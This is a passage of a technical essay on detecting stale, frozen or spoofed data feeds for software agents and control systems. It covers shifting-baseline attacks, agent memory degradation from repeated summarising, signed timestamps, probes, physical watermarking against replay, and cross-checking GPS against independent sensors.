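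Chan-Tin and colleagues trace the weakness to a computer's need to accept some updates from others and, because real networks change, to judge them by recent history. Anyone who supplies part of that history can gradually widen the range of what looks normal.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far such a reference can move. Their detector accepts any input within a fixed distance of the average of its stored data, then adds the input to the average. Suppose it starts with $n$ inputs and someone hostile supplies the next $i$. Measured in multiples of the accepted distance, the average moves by at most

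$$\ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)\ \text{if it keeps everything}, \qquad \frac{i}{n}\ \text{if it keeps only } n \text{ inputs.}$$

With $n = 1{,}000$, moving the average by five times the accepted distance takes at least 147,000 inputs if the detector never forgets and 5,000 if it does. Displacement grew steadily with the number of hostile inputs whether the detector discarded the oldest input, a random one or the one most similar to the new input. Kloft and Laskov found that two restrictions greatly reduce displacement. One limits the share of inputs an attacker can supply, and the other stops the detector from learning when it starts rejecting too many legitimate inputs.

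In 2011, *Securing Application-Level Topology Estimation Networks*, by Becker, Seibert and colleagues, responded to the frog-boiling work by training decision trees to detect attacks from the network's median error and how it had changed over the last few time steps. On 500 real machines, the trees detected 96 to 98 per cent of frog-boiling samples and raised false alarms on 3 to 5 per cent of normal ones. In simulation, they still detected about 98 per cent when the attack ran up to a thousand times more slowly.

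That last figure may overstate how well the trees detect attacks. The researchers trained them on a random 90 per cent of the samples and tested them on the rest, so neighbouring moments from the same attack could appear in both sets. The attack also filled the whole later part of each run, so the trees may partly have learned to tell late samples from early ones. The trees also needed labelled examples of attacks and plenty of normal data. When only 5 to 8 per cent of a run on the real machines was free of attack, they raised false alarms on 52 to 95 per cent of the normal samples.

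### Slow drift in a drone's position

In *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, Panda and Guo (2025) tested detectors on a simulated drone that used satellite signals to steer around a moving obstacle. Partway through each flight, false signals gradually shifted the drone's estimated position over 50 time steps. A neural network in the drone's control software scored how well the flight was likely to go, and the detector monitored that score rather than the position.

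The method, Bayesian online change-point detection, keeps a probability for every possible length of time since the last change. With each new score it does the following:

1. It calculates how well the score fits the values since each possible starting point.
2. It lengthens each of these periods by one step and adjusts its probability according to the fit.
3. It sets aside some probability for a change having happened just now.
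4. It raises an alarm if the most probable time since the last change is very short.

Panda and Guo took the Bayesian method's starting average and spread from normal flights, which gave it a fixed point of comparison. They compared it with three alternatives, including the Page-Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM that usually measures each value against the average of all values so far. Across 20 test flights, the Bayesian method was close to perfect, while Page-Hinkley often missed the attack or caught it late. The paper shows these results only in a chart, without exact rates.

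The difference is what one would expect between a fixed and a moving reference, but the study doesn't isolate that cause, and the settings of each test may have mattered as much. The choice of signal also helped, because it turned a slow drift in position into a clear change in the score. In normal flights the score rose towards zero as the drone neared its goal, but after the attack it stayed low. The Bayesian method also updates its average within each period, so a slow enough drift could in principle shift that average too.

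### Keeping an old reference

The obvious remedy is to test the feed against both a frozen reference, taken from a period when someone verified that the feed was working, and a moving one. The moving reference shows sudden changes, and the frozen one shows how far conditions have drifted since that period. The frozen sample doesn't have to be perfect. In *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes*, contaminating 10 per cent of the reference sample raised the estimated normal rate to 10.8, but detection took only slightly longer and the monitor missed nothing. According to the paper, this shouldn't be expected for every kind of contamination.

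A frozen reference keeps causing unwanted alarms when the world changes for good reasons. Suppose a shop extends its returns period and messages about returns rise permanently, by half a standard deviation of the daily count. A matched CUSUM with $h = 9.21$ will raise an alarm about 74 days after the change, and about 74 days after each reset, until someone replaces the reference. A moving reference with a lag of 50 days would probably absorb the same change without an alarm. That is convenient here, but it would be dangerous if a fault had caused the rise, and the counts alone don't show the cause.

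According to *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022), the original version of this method implicitly relies on values returning to their baseline, so it fails after a permanent shift. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* uses a compromise, restarting the reference at each detected change and letting it grow until the next one. This adapts quickly and keeps a long memory in quiet periods, but it still depends on detecting the change, and it is most likely to miss slow changes.

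Someone should therefore decide deliberately whether to replace a frozen reference. A reference that software refreshes every month without a check is a moving reference with a lag of up to a month. Before accepting new data as normal, the operator needs an explanation for the change, such as the new returns policy, and some evidence that it accounts for the whole change.

Another remedy is to reset the agent's picture periodically to a trusted measurement. If the picture drifts by $c$ per day and the agent resets it every $T$ days, the error stays below about $cT$ plus the measurement's own error. In the stockroom that loses a hundred items in three months, a monthly count of the shelves would keep the agent's total within about 35 items of the truth. The operator can also estimate the speed of the drift from the size of each correction and use it to decide how often to count. An independent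 position fix every two hours would have limited the error to about a mile on the *Royal Majesty*, which drifted at half a knot.

This remedy handles legitimate change well because it measures the current state of the world rather than checking whether that state looks normal. The drawback is that somebody has to close the stockroom and count, and any error in the count becomes an error in the agent's picture of the world.

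### Memories rewritten from memories

A language-model agent that summarises its own memory may create a moving reference without anyone intending it, because each summary is based on the last. For example, its notes might record that a user "usually skips dairy at lunch", the next summary might say "avoids dairy", and a later one "can't eat dairy". Each version is close to the one before, so a check that compares only neighbouring versions would pass them all. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors compound with repeated summarising if the agent discards the originals, and stay roughly flat if it keeps them. It also notes that memory benchmarks rarely measure this.

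The most direct evidence comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They chose 19 puzzles that involve finding the rule behind a few patterns of coloured squares. GPT-5.4 solved all of them without any memory. It then wrote lessons from the puzzles and their correct solutions, updating its notes after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved only 52.6 per cent of the same puzzles using its notes. When it instead summarised all the puzzles in a single update each round, it still solved every one.

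To find the cause, the researchers varied what the model could do during an update and measured its accuracy on a longer stream of puzzles:

| How GPT-5.4 updated its memory | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing notes | 43.2 |
| Only added notes, with earlier ones visible | 50.0 |
| Added and deleted notes, without rewriting | 64.0 |
| Only added notes, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Kept the raw records, without summarising | 76.6 |

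Of the two versions that only added notes, the one that hid the earlier notes was 20 points more accurate. This suggests that old summaries were distorting new ones, much as a moving reference carries earlier errors forward. But accuracy was still lower than with the raw records, so the model was also losing information the first time it summarised.

The problem also affected stronger models. When Zhang and colleagues let coding agents manage their own memory on similar puzzles, GPT-5.5 rose from 78 per cent without memory to a peak of 80, then fell to 68 after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 to 58, then fell to 48, which was still better than with no memory.

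Other results are milder. *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) ran a memory system through 20 rounds of reorganisation on long conversations, about ten times the usual number. The share of invented content fell slightly, from 26.6 to 24.7 per cent, but retention of rare facts and the quality of answers both fell by about 12 to 13 per cent. The system lets faded memories recover, which may explain its stability. Losing rare facts could still make change harder to detect, because exceptions are often the first sign of it. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* warns that summarising can remove these exceptions and make an agent less sensitive to anomalies.

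These studies measure how well agents solve puzzles or answer questions, so they are only indirect evidence about an agent's picture of its surroundings. But they support keeping the original records and checking each new summary against both those records and the previous summary. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a similar check, which measures the distance between the embedding of the current memory and that of a fixed reference ledger. Such a check could catch "can't eat dairy", but it would not detect that the user had since started eating dairy at lunch, because the original record would be out of date too.

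## Canary signals that show whether a feed is live

A frozen feed can pass every check described so far. A canary signal, such as a planted value, gives the agent something specific to look for. The simplest canary is a regular message showing that a machine is running. The most demanding is a secret random signal that the agent adds to its own actions and then looks for in the feed.

### Heartbeats

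A heartbeat is a short message that a feed sends at fixed intervals, even when there is no news. If several in a row fail to arrive, the receiver raises an alarm. This helps when silence could mean either no news or a broken feed. For example, an agent that watches an inbox for cancellations can't tell a quiet afternoon from a broken connection unless some message is due every minute.

If each heartbeat is lost independently with probability $p$, and the alarm sounds after $m$ losses in a row, false alarms occur about once every $1/p^m$ heartbeats. With one heartbeat a minute, a 1 per cent loss rate and $m = 3$, a false alarm occurs about once every two years, while a real breakdown sets off the alarm within about three minutes. False alarms will be more frequent in practice, because a network fault that loses one message usually loses the next one too.

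Heartbeats only detect when a sender has stopped sending. The purchasing agent's database server could send one every minute even though the job that refreshes its figures stopped on Tuesday. The Royal Majesty's receiver also kept transmitting. It is better for the refresh job to send the heartbeat as its last step, after copying the new figures. Even then, anyone who deliberately freezes the feed can keep sending heartbeats.

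### Signed timestamps that soon expire

A digital signature proves that the holder of a secret key approved a file and that nobody has altered it since. The signature stays valid as the file ages, so someone who controls a download server can keep offering last year's version of a program, with security holes the publisher has since fixed, and it will still pass a signature check.

The Update Framework, or TUF, is a specification for software updaters that guards against this "indefinite freeze attack", among others. Work on it began in 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. The publisher stores several small signed files alongside the programs. One lists the programs with their hashes, which are short fingerprints of their contents, and a snapshot file lists the current version of each such list. A timestamp file contains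 the snapshot's version number and usually its hash, along with an expiry date. An automated process signs a new timestamp file at regular intervals. In outline, a client looking for updates then does the following:

1. It notes the current time.
2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature.
3. It checks that the version number is no lower than that of the last timestamp file it accepted.
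4. It checks that the file had not expired at the time noted in step 1. If it had, the client discards the file, stops and reports a possible freeze attack.
5. It downloads the snapshot and the list of programs, and checks that they match what the timestamp file led it to expect.

An expired timestamp can also mean that the publisher's signing process has failed or that the client's clock is wrong. TUF leaves the response to the updater.

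The expiry date sets the longest possible detection delay. TUF's *Roles and metadata* recommends a short one for the timestamp file, but how short depends on the use. A status page from Sigstore (2025), a service for signing open-source software, lists a timestamp file valid for seven days and a snapshot valid until 2035. Thomson Reuters (2026) also allows seven days for the timestamp. A week is reasonable for software, but a purchasing agent could place many bad orders in that time. However, every client raises a false alarm if the signing process is down for longer than the expiry period, so a shorter period makes false alarms more likely.

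The root file, which lists the valid keys, also needs an expiry date. Someone who controls the server can withhold a new root file without stealing a key, and clients will trust the old one until it expires. The same two status pages showed that expiry was nearly five months away for Sigstore and almost a year away for Thomson Reuters. The delay matters most if someone steals the timestamp key, which has to stay on a connected machine for automatic signing. Clients that never receive the new root file would keep accepting the thief's timestamps until the old file expires.

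An agent's data supplier could sign a statement every few minutes saying that stock file 8,312 is the newest and that the statement is valid until 14:15. The process that signs the statement must be the one that has just read the new figures. Otherwise, it may put a valid new signature on old data.

A nonce, a random number used only once, lets an agent check that a feed is live without synchronised clocks. The agent sends the number with its question, and the supplier includes it in the signed reply. A saved reply can't contain a number the agent has only just chosen. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues explain how cryptographers use nonces to stop people from replaying old messages in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*. However, the supplier has to sign each reply separately, which a server that only stores copies of files cannot do.

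### Questions with known answers

Signed timestamps show that a reply is recent, but its content may still be wrong. A probe tests the content by asking a question whose answer the operator already knows. For instance, the operator of a purchasing agent could add an invented supplier to the database and periodically ask for its price. A wrong price would mean that part of the data had changed or gone missing.

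If a fraction $f$ of the items is altered, and the probes are a random sample of items that nobody can tell from the rest, then $k$ probes hit at least one altered item with probability

$$1 - (1-f)^k.$$

For 95 per cent detection, $k$ is roughly $3/f$:

| Share of items altered | Probes needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Probes can also fail for harmless reasons, such as a brief timeout. If one probe in a thousand fails this way, a batch of 299 has a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm, so the software should repeat a failed probe before alerting anyone.

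The formula works only if nobody can recognise the probes. Someone who recognises all of them can answer them correctly and alter everything else without being detected. If they recognise half of the 299, the chance of detection falls from 95 to 78 per cent. A supplier called "Test Company" is easy to recognise, as is a probe that arrives at exactly three o'clock every morning.

A cloud storage provider that knows which blocks of a file will be checked could keep those and lose the others. *StealthGuard*, by Azraoui, Elkhiyaoui and colleagues, describes a scheme in which the owner hides randomly valued blocks, called watchdogs, in a file before handing it to the provider. The owner later checks some of the watchdogs, using queries that don't reveal to the provider which ones they concern. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, instead samples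 random blocks of the original data, so every block can act as a probe and the provider has no special blocks to recognise. Both schemes test whether the provider still has the data the owner gave it, not whether that data is current, so a faithfully stored price list would pass even if every price in it were out of date.

A probe can expose a frozen feed only if the correct answer has changed since the freeze. If 1 per cent of stock figures change each day, a one-day freeze makes 1 per cent of the answers wrong, and the table again gives 299 probes. An operator can instead plant one record and give it a new random value every hour. If the whole database freezes, a single query of that record after its next change will detect the freeze.

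Random probes are poor at catching a targeted change. If someone falsifies a single price among 100,000, 299 random probes have only a 0.3 per cent chance of hitting it. Operators should therefore choose some probes from the items that the agent's most expensive decisions depend on.

Planted records can also mislead the agent, which might order paper from an invented supplier. The software has to remove them before the agent plans, without marking them in a way the feed's operator can see.

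Security teams also plant false records and passwords as decoys to expose intruders, and some call these canaries. A decoy raises an alarm when someone touches it, whereas a canary signal in a feed raises one when it fails to come back as expected. An untouched decoy is a good sign for security, but it doesn't show whether a feed is live.

### A secret random signal in the agent's own actions

With physical watermarking, an agent makes small random changes in the world and checks that the feed shows them. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed this in 2009 to protect industrial plants from replay attacks, in which an attacker records a plant's normal readings and plays them back to the controller while damaging the equipment. *Physical Authentication of Control Systems* (Mo, Weerakkody and Sinopoli, 2015) gives Stuxnet as a warning example. Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at a uranium enrichment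 plant in Iran and hid its activity partly by replaying earlier readings.

An ordinary residual test can miss a replay. The controller predicts each reading from its estimate of the plant's state and its own commands. Once the replay begins, the controller gradually adjusts that estimate to fit the recorded readings and bases its next commands on it. Soon its predictions fit the recording, and the residuals look normal. Weerakkody and colleagues describe common conditions under which the chance of an alarm falls to the ordinary false alarm rate.

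Mo and Sinopoli's controller therefore adds a random value to each command:

$$u_k = u_k^* + \Delta u_k,$$

where $u_k^*$ is the command it would otherwise have given at step $k$. It draws $\Delta u_k$ from a normal distribution with an average of zero. As *Sequential Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Watermarking* (2018) points out, an attacker may know this distribution as long as the individual values stay secret.

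Since the controller knows each value, it includes the expected effect in its prediction. A live reading contains the same effect, so the two cancel out in the residual. A recording contains the effects of earlier random values, which don't match the current ones, and this makes the residuals $z_i$ more variable. With a single sensor whose residuals normally have variance $\sigma^2$, the controller calculates

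$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{z_i^2}{\sigma^2}$$

over the last $N$ steps and raises an alarm if $g$ exceeds a threshold. For a live feed, $g$ averages $N$. If a replay raises the variance of the residuals by $s^2$, the average becomes $N(1 + s^2/\sigma^2)$.

The random values also make the plant perform worse. Control engineers measure this with a penalty that combines deviations from the target with the effort used to correct them. Weerakkody and colleagues simulated four linked water tanks and illustrated detection with a watermark that increased this penalty by 30 per cent. Smaller watermarks degrade performance less but are harder to find in the readings.

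### How long the test takes

A simple version of the test measures the correlation between the watermark and the readings. Suppose this correlation is 0.1 when the feed is live, so the watermark causes 1 per cent of the variance in the readings. The correlation is zero in a replay. If the controller measures the correlation over $n$ steps, its estimate has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

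For a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the threshold must lie 3.09 standard errors below 0.1. To detect 95 per cent of replays, it must lie 1.645 standard errors above zero. Both conditions hold if

$$0.1 = \frac{3.09 + 1.645}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \approx 2{,}240.$$

The controller then raises an alarm if the correlation between the residuals and the watermark falls below 0.035. With one reading per second, the test takes 37 minutes. In the same simple model, a test using the sum of squared residuals would need about 110,000 steps, or about 31 hours, for the same error rates. This is because the replay makes the residuals only about 2 per cent more variable, and the sum of squares doesn't measure their correlation with the watermark.

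The number of steps is inversely proportional to the square of the correlation, so doubling the variance of a weak watermark halves the number of steps. According to *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (Naha, Teixeira and colleagues, 2020), the extra control cost is proportional to the variance, so it doubles too.

Naha and colleagues replaced the fixed number of steps with a CUSUM, a running total used to detect slow drift. At each step, it adds the joint log-likelihood ratio of the residual and the latest watermark value. During a replay, the controller subtracts the watermark's expected effect from a reading that doesn't contain it, so the residual contains the watermark with its sign reversed, and the total rises. In simulations, this test detected replays sooner than an earlier watermark test at the same control cost. When a command takes two steps to affect the readings, they compare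 each residual with the watermark from two steps earlier.

### Tests on a water network and a robot

Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra (2022), in *A Practical Physical Watermarking Approach to Detect Replay Attacks in a CPS*, tested watermarking on a real, scaled-down water distribution network with six consumer tanks. In their scenario, a thief diverts water while replaying normal readings, a kind of theft the plant's existing detector had missed. The researchers took control of the inlet valves and set each at random between 25 and 45 per cent open, a range that still met demand on average. They then used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to check whether the residuals showed the watermark. The table gives the percentage of replays detected.

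| Readings per test | First five tanks | Sixth tank |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67–88 | 53 |
| 60 | 72–91 | 57 |
| 120 | 89–100 | 60 |
| 250 | 100 | 71 |
| 500 | 100 | 81 |

Ahmed and colleagues chose samples of 250 readings because smaller samples of normal data varied enough to cause more false alarms. The thief's recording was made before the watermark was switched on. The team did not test a recording made while the watermark was running, which would be harder to tell from live data.

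The plant's equipment limited the design. The flow meter didn't register valve movements that were small or outside the chosen range, and the flow needed time to settle after each change. Frequent movement also uses energy and wears out the valve. A device that can only be fully on or off may not allow a watermark.

Recent work extends the method to systems whose behaviour is harder to model. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) describes how to design watermarks for nonlinear systems, where the usual exact formulas for detection and control performance don't apply. *DynaMark* (2025) adjusts the size of the watermark while a machine-tool controller is running.

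Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, applied that idea to a simulated robot arm that used a camera to reach a target while avoiding a person's moving arm. A neural network learned to predict how each command should change a condensed version of the camera image, and the detector compared that prediction with the images that arrived. It caught 29 of 30 replays after they began, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds, or about 37 camera frames. In the remaining run, the alarm went off before the replay started. Without a watermark, the same detector caught no replays.

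The watermark also caused false alarms in 6 of 30 runs with no replay, compared with none when it was off. That rate would be far too high for a robot that works all day. The researchers say the way to reduce false alarms is to improve image prediction.

### An opponent who learns the watermark

In *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2016), Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro considered an opponent who can also read the controller's commands. The opponent uses these and the sensor readings to work out how the plant responds, then forges readings that contain the right watermark. The researchers ran 500 simulations of a simplified chemical plant. In the median run, the alarm was on for more than 90 per cent of an ordinary replay attack, but for only about 20 per cent of an attack by the opponent who had learned the watermark.

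Their remedy is to keep switching between several kinds of random noise so that the opponent has to start learning again. In their simulations, switching every 7 steps worked better than switching every 20, and both worked better than not switching. Ahmed and colleagues add that the opponent needs some readings to learn each new pattern and may be caught in the meantime. But someone who can read every command as it goes out still has what they need to forge readings, so keeping the commands secret is probably more important than varying the noise. Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli had already proposed a design for cases where the opponent knows the plant and sees some of the live commands and readings in *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking* (2014).

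Other attacks leave the watermark intact. If someone adds a small false amount to each live reading, the test finds nothing wrong. Weerakkody and colleagues suggest attaching extra components and sensors to the plant. The components' behaviour changes at random according to a secret key, so interference with the main plant disturbs them in ways that an outsider can't predict. In a simulation with the water tanks, the detector easily exposed an opponent who knew the plant but not the key. It did not detect an opponent who also knew how the extra components were changing.

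### Reading back a random change

A tool-using agent can copy the idea of a watermark without most of the noise. The measured results above come from machines, so what follows is an extrapolation to software. Suppose the purchasing agent orders through one system and reads stock levels from a reporting database:

1. The agent's software generates a random code and writes it through the ordering system into the comment field of a test item that nobody buys.
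2. It waits for as long as a change normally takes to reach the reporting database.
3. It reads the comment field there.
4. If it finds an earlier code, it looks up when it wrote that code, which shows how old the database's copy is.

The code either matches or it doesn't, so one attempt is enough, where the earlier example needed 2,240 steps. The agent must read the code back by a different route, because the ordering system may return the agent's own text from a cache, which would not test the reporting database. A slow update may also trigger an alarm, so the waiting time has to allow for busy days.

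Someone who notices the test item can keep that one entry current and freeze the rest. The agent can make this harder by hiding the random change in its ordinary work. For example, it might toss a coin to decide whether to order 20 or 21 boxes of paper, and later check that the recorded delivery matches. Someone who invents the records without seeing the orders would have about a one in a thousand chance ($1/2^{10}$) of matching ten such choices in a row.

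The method works in other settings too. An agent that relies on a security camera could switch a lamp on and off in a random pattern and look for the pattern in the video. One that reads an inbox could use an outside account to send that inbox a message with a random subject line. The agent needs permission to make these changes, and they must not set off other automated processes. An agent can't make a harmless random change to the weather or to a share price, so for those feeds it has to rely on nonces, signed timestamps or a second source.

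### What gets past a working canary

A canary tests only the path it travels. When the random code appears in the reporting database, the agent knows that the ordering system, the refresh job and the database are passing on changes, but not whether staff have recorded the items they broke that week. The count may therefore still not match what is on the shelves. Similarly, someone who controls an inbox can let every test message through and still withhold an important cancellation.

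Even a watermark would have missed the fault on the Royal Majesty. Suppose the autopilot had made small random course changes and checked for them in the position reports. Because the receiver was working by dead reckoning, each change would have appeared exactly as expected. The test would have correctly shown that the position feed was responding to the ship's movements, but it would have missed the drift.

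## Checking one source against another that does not share its errors

A canary signal can show that a feed is live, but not that everything in it is true. To check the content, an agent can compare the feed with an independent source, meaning one whose errors have a different cause. This can expose faults and deceptions that can't be detected from either source alone, but only if the two are in fact independent.

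### Predicting one source from another

The software uses one source to predict what another should report, then subtracts the prediction from the actual report to get the residual. Suppose a database lists 400 boxes of paper, while a scale under the shelves indicates 370. If the database's count has a standard deviation of 5 boxes and the scale's estimate one of 12, and their errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

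$$\sqrt{5^2 + 12^2} = 13.$$

The gap of 30 boxes is 2.3 standard deviations, which chance would produce about one time in 50. An alarm set at three standard deviations would not sound until the gap reached 39 boxes.

To compare several quantities at once, such as a ship's position north and east, engineers usually calculate

$$q = r^{\mathsf T} S^{-1} r,$$

where $r$ is the list of residuals and $S$ describes how they normally vary, separately and together. With two quantities and nothing wrong, $q$ exceeds a threshold $\lambda$ with probability $e^{-\lambda/2}$. A ship that runs the test every 250 seconds and accepts one false alarm a month needs a threshold of about 18.5.

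If two sources share an error, it cancels out of the residual, the difference between them, no matter how large it is, as happened on the Royal Majesty. The residual also doesn't show which source is wrong, so an agent needs at least one more source to find out.

### How many sources an agent needs

*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) studies systems in which an attacker has corrupted some of the sensors and can make them report anything. Let $s$ be the number of the agent's sources that are corrupted, and let the state be everything the agent wants to know.

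- **Detection:** the agent can detect any falsification that would mislead it about the state if, after the removal of any $s$ sources, the rest still determine the state.
- **Correction:** the agent can recover the true state if the same holds after the removal of any $2s$ sources.

The reasoning compares two possible states, $a$ and $b$. If only $s$ sources would report differently in the two states, someone who controls those sources can make every reading fit $b$ when $a$ is true, so the agent sees no disagreement. If $2s$ sources would report differently, someone who falsifies half of them leaves $s$ sources pointing to $a$ and $s$ to $b$. The agent sees the conflict but can't resolve it, because it would receive the same readings if $b$ were true and someone had falsified the other half.

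When every source reports the same quantity and one may be corrupted, an agent needs two sources in total to detect the error and three to correct it. If two may be corrupted, it needs three to detect the error and five to correct it. No method can guarantee correction once half the sources are corrupt.

An additional source helps only with the quantities it reports. An agent with five sources for a hotel's price and one for its cancellation terms can correct two false prices, but it can't detect a false cancellation term. The number of false sources, $s$, also has to include every source that a single cause can affect. If one failed server supplies three of an agent's five feeds, $s$ is 3, and a majority vote will give the wrong answer.

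Fawzi and colleagues assume that the agent has an exact model of the system and that honest sensors have no noise. In practice, sensor noise can hide small falsifications. Finding how many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate can also be slow, because a direct method examines up to $2^p$ combinations of $p$ sensors, or about a million for 20 sensors and a trillion for 40. Recovering the state is computationally hard in general, and the faster method that Fawzi's group proposes guarantees the right answer only under stricter conditions.

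### A yacht steered off course

In June 2013, Bhatti and Humphreys tested a comparison of this kind on a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with its captain's cooperation. They fed the ship's GPS receivers false positions that made it appear to drift sideways. The captain corrected for the apparent drift and steered the ship off course, while the display showed it close to the planned track.

The researchers later ran their detector on the recorded data. It predicted the ship's position from the ship's heading, its speed through the water and a model of how currents and wind usually vary, then compared the prediction with GPS. In the first stage of the trial, the false position drifted at half a metre per second, about one knot. The detector raised no alarm before the error reached 200 metres, the limit the researchers had set to represent a narrow harbour approach. The error took about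 seven minutes to grow that large, which left time for only one or two tests. In the next stage, the drift sped up to two metres per second. In four of the five test timings the researchers tried, the detector then raised an alarm before the error reached 700 metres.

The ship's speed log was out of order, so the researchers assumed a constant 15 knots. The result would probably have been poor even with a working log, because their theoretical calculation assumes one and still gives a chance of about 90 per cent, in the worst case, of passing the 200-metre limit unnoticed.

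The timing of tests also matters in that calculation. The drift between tests is too small to stand out if they are too close together, but the ship can reach danger before the next test if they are far apart. For a limit of three kilometres and one false alarm a month, the worst-case chance of missing the deception was 67 per cent even at the best interval, about 100 minutes. The chance fell to almost zero only for limits of seven kilometres or more.

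As with the Royal Majesty's dead reckoning, the difficulty comes from ocean currents, which a compass and a speed log don't measure. Without GPS, these instruments can't determine the ship's position, so the ship doesn't meet the condition for detecting even a single corrupted source. Currents can make the predicted position differ from GPS even when GPS is correct, so the alarm threshold has to allow for that difference.

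Bhatti and Humphreys write that comparing radar echoes from coasts and buoys with charts would help considerably. But echoes and charts often line up poorly even in normal conditions, because of tides, coarse charts and measurement errors, and many crews don't trust the comparison.

### An airliner on approach

Inertial sensors, which measure an aircraft's acceleration and rotation without an outside signal, did much better in a simulation. In *An INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Vehicle Position*, Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues (2017) used them to check satellite navigation on a Boeing 747 coming in to land.

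Their monitor predicts each satellite measurement from the inertial readings, calculates $q$ as above, and sums the values over the whole approach. The researchers then worked out mathematically which false signals would be most dangerous. They evaluated the monitor by the probability that the altitude estimate is off by more than 10 metres without an alarm having sounded.

If the person sending the signals always knew the aircraft's exact position, a deception lasting 140 seconds had about a six in a million chance of succeeding. For deceptions shorter than 135 seconds, the chance was below one in ten million. Deceptions that lasted long enough became likely to succeed because they could gradually corrupt the inertial system's calibration.

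An attacker can't realistically know the aircraft's position perfectly, however. The false signals have to match the aircraft's movements, including its response to the deception, so any error in tracking the aircraft adds noise to the signals. The inertial readings don't contain that noise, and the monitor accumulates the discrepancy. With a tracking error of more than 4 millimetres, the probability of an undetected dangerous error always stayed below one in a billion, the strictest requirement in aviation.

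The aircraft has an advantage over the ship because its inertial sensors register a gust of wind that pushes it, while the ship's compass and speed log do not register a current that carries it. The aircraft's approach also lasts only a few minutes, which limits how far the inertial estimate can drift. The result depends on high-grade sensors, a correct model of their errors and a monitor already running when the deception begins. Tanıl and colleagues left the case where the deception begins before the monitor to future work.

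### Comparing sources and blending them

Many systems blend several sources into one estimate. A self-driving car typically combines satellite positions and inertial readings with lidar, a laser scanner whose measurements the car matches to a stored map. Blending averages out random errors and usually gives a more accurate position than any single source, but it can also hide the disagreement that would show that one source is wrong.

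Suppose the car gives the satellite position $z_1$ a weight $w$ and the lidar position $z_2$ the rest:

$$\hat{x} = w z_1 + (1-w) z_2.$$

The satellite position then differs from the blended estimate by $(1-w)$ times the gap between the sources, and the lidar position differs by $w$ times the gap. If the satellite position is a metre off, the lidar is correct and $w$ is 0.8, the blended estimate is 20 centimetres from the satellite position and 80 centimetres from the lidar position. A rule that discards readings more than 50 centimetres from the estimate would then discard the correct lidar reading and keep the false satellite one.

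*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) found this effect in the positioning software of Baidu's Apollo, a self-driving system then used in robotaxis in China. The software's average error in normal conditions was about 5 centimetres. Blending offered protection most of the time. In 76 per cent of the ten-second periods studied, even the most damaging false satellite positions moved the estimate by less than the 90 centimetres needed to put the car off a local road. In 14 per cent, however, they could move it by more than two metres. The software's estimate was unusually uncertain in these periods, so the software gave the satellite data more weight. Eventually it rejected the accurate lidar readings as outliers, so they no longer corrected the estimate.

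Given two minutes and settings tuned to each recording, the deception shifted the estimated position far enough to put the car off the road in at least 97 per cent of attempts. The researchers used recorded sensor data and a simulator, not real cars in traffic, and Baidu's was the only production-grade software they could obtain.

That study found that the car's motion had little influence, but *The Ghost Navigator* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that blended estimates were easier to pull away from the true position when the car was accelerating or cruising at high speed. Taking this into account raised the success rate of a staged deception from 59.5 to 82 per cent for making the car leave the road, and from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent for making it enter the wrong lane. A blending system's average success rate can therefore hide conditions in which the system is much weaker.

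A source left out of the blend can still expose the problem. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, compared Apollo's blended position with a camera's measurement of the car's distance from the lane markings. They fed the gap between the two into a CUSUM. In normal driving, the two measurements always agreed to within 60 centimetres. On 562 recordings with false satellite data, the comparison detected every attack with no false alarms. On average, it did so before the car was half a metre off. An alternative that predicted the car's movement from a physical model did little better than guessing.

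The perfect score comes from the best of a range of thresholds, chosen on the same recordings used to measure it, so some errors are likely on new roads. The recordings came from normal drives, so the researchers had to calculate what the camera would have shown during the deception, but they also repeated the test successfully with a real vehicle. The method needs visible lane markings, and someone could try to deceive the camera too.

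When a language-model agent reads five web pages and writes one summary, it blends the sources. If four pages give an old price and one gives the new price, the summary may mention only the old one. Recording what each page said, and where they disagree, before writing the summary would be safer. The agent should also leave one source out of the summary and check the result against it.

### What independence means for a software agent

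Sources that look separate often have a common origin. On a ship, for example, a satellite compass gets its heading from GPS, and the positions that nearby ships broadcast come from their own GPS receivers. After the Royal Majesty accident, ships began to carry a second GPS receiver as standard. The second receiver helps if a cable breaks, but a false signal would cause errors in both receivers.

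For a software agent, common origins are often harder to see:

- Two news sites may report that a factory has closed because both copied the same agency story. If the story is wrong, so are both sites, and finding ten more copies adds no evidence.
- A stock-lookup tool and a sales dashboard may read the same database. If the database froze on Tuesday, they will agree perfectly on Thursday.
- Two language models may have learned the same outdated fact from similar training data.

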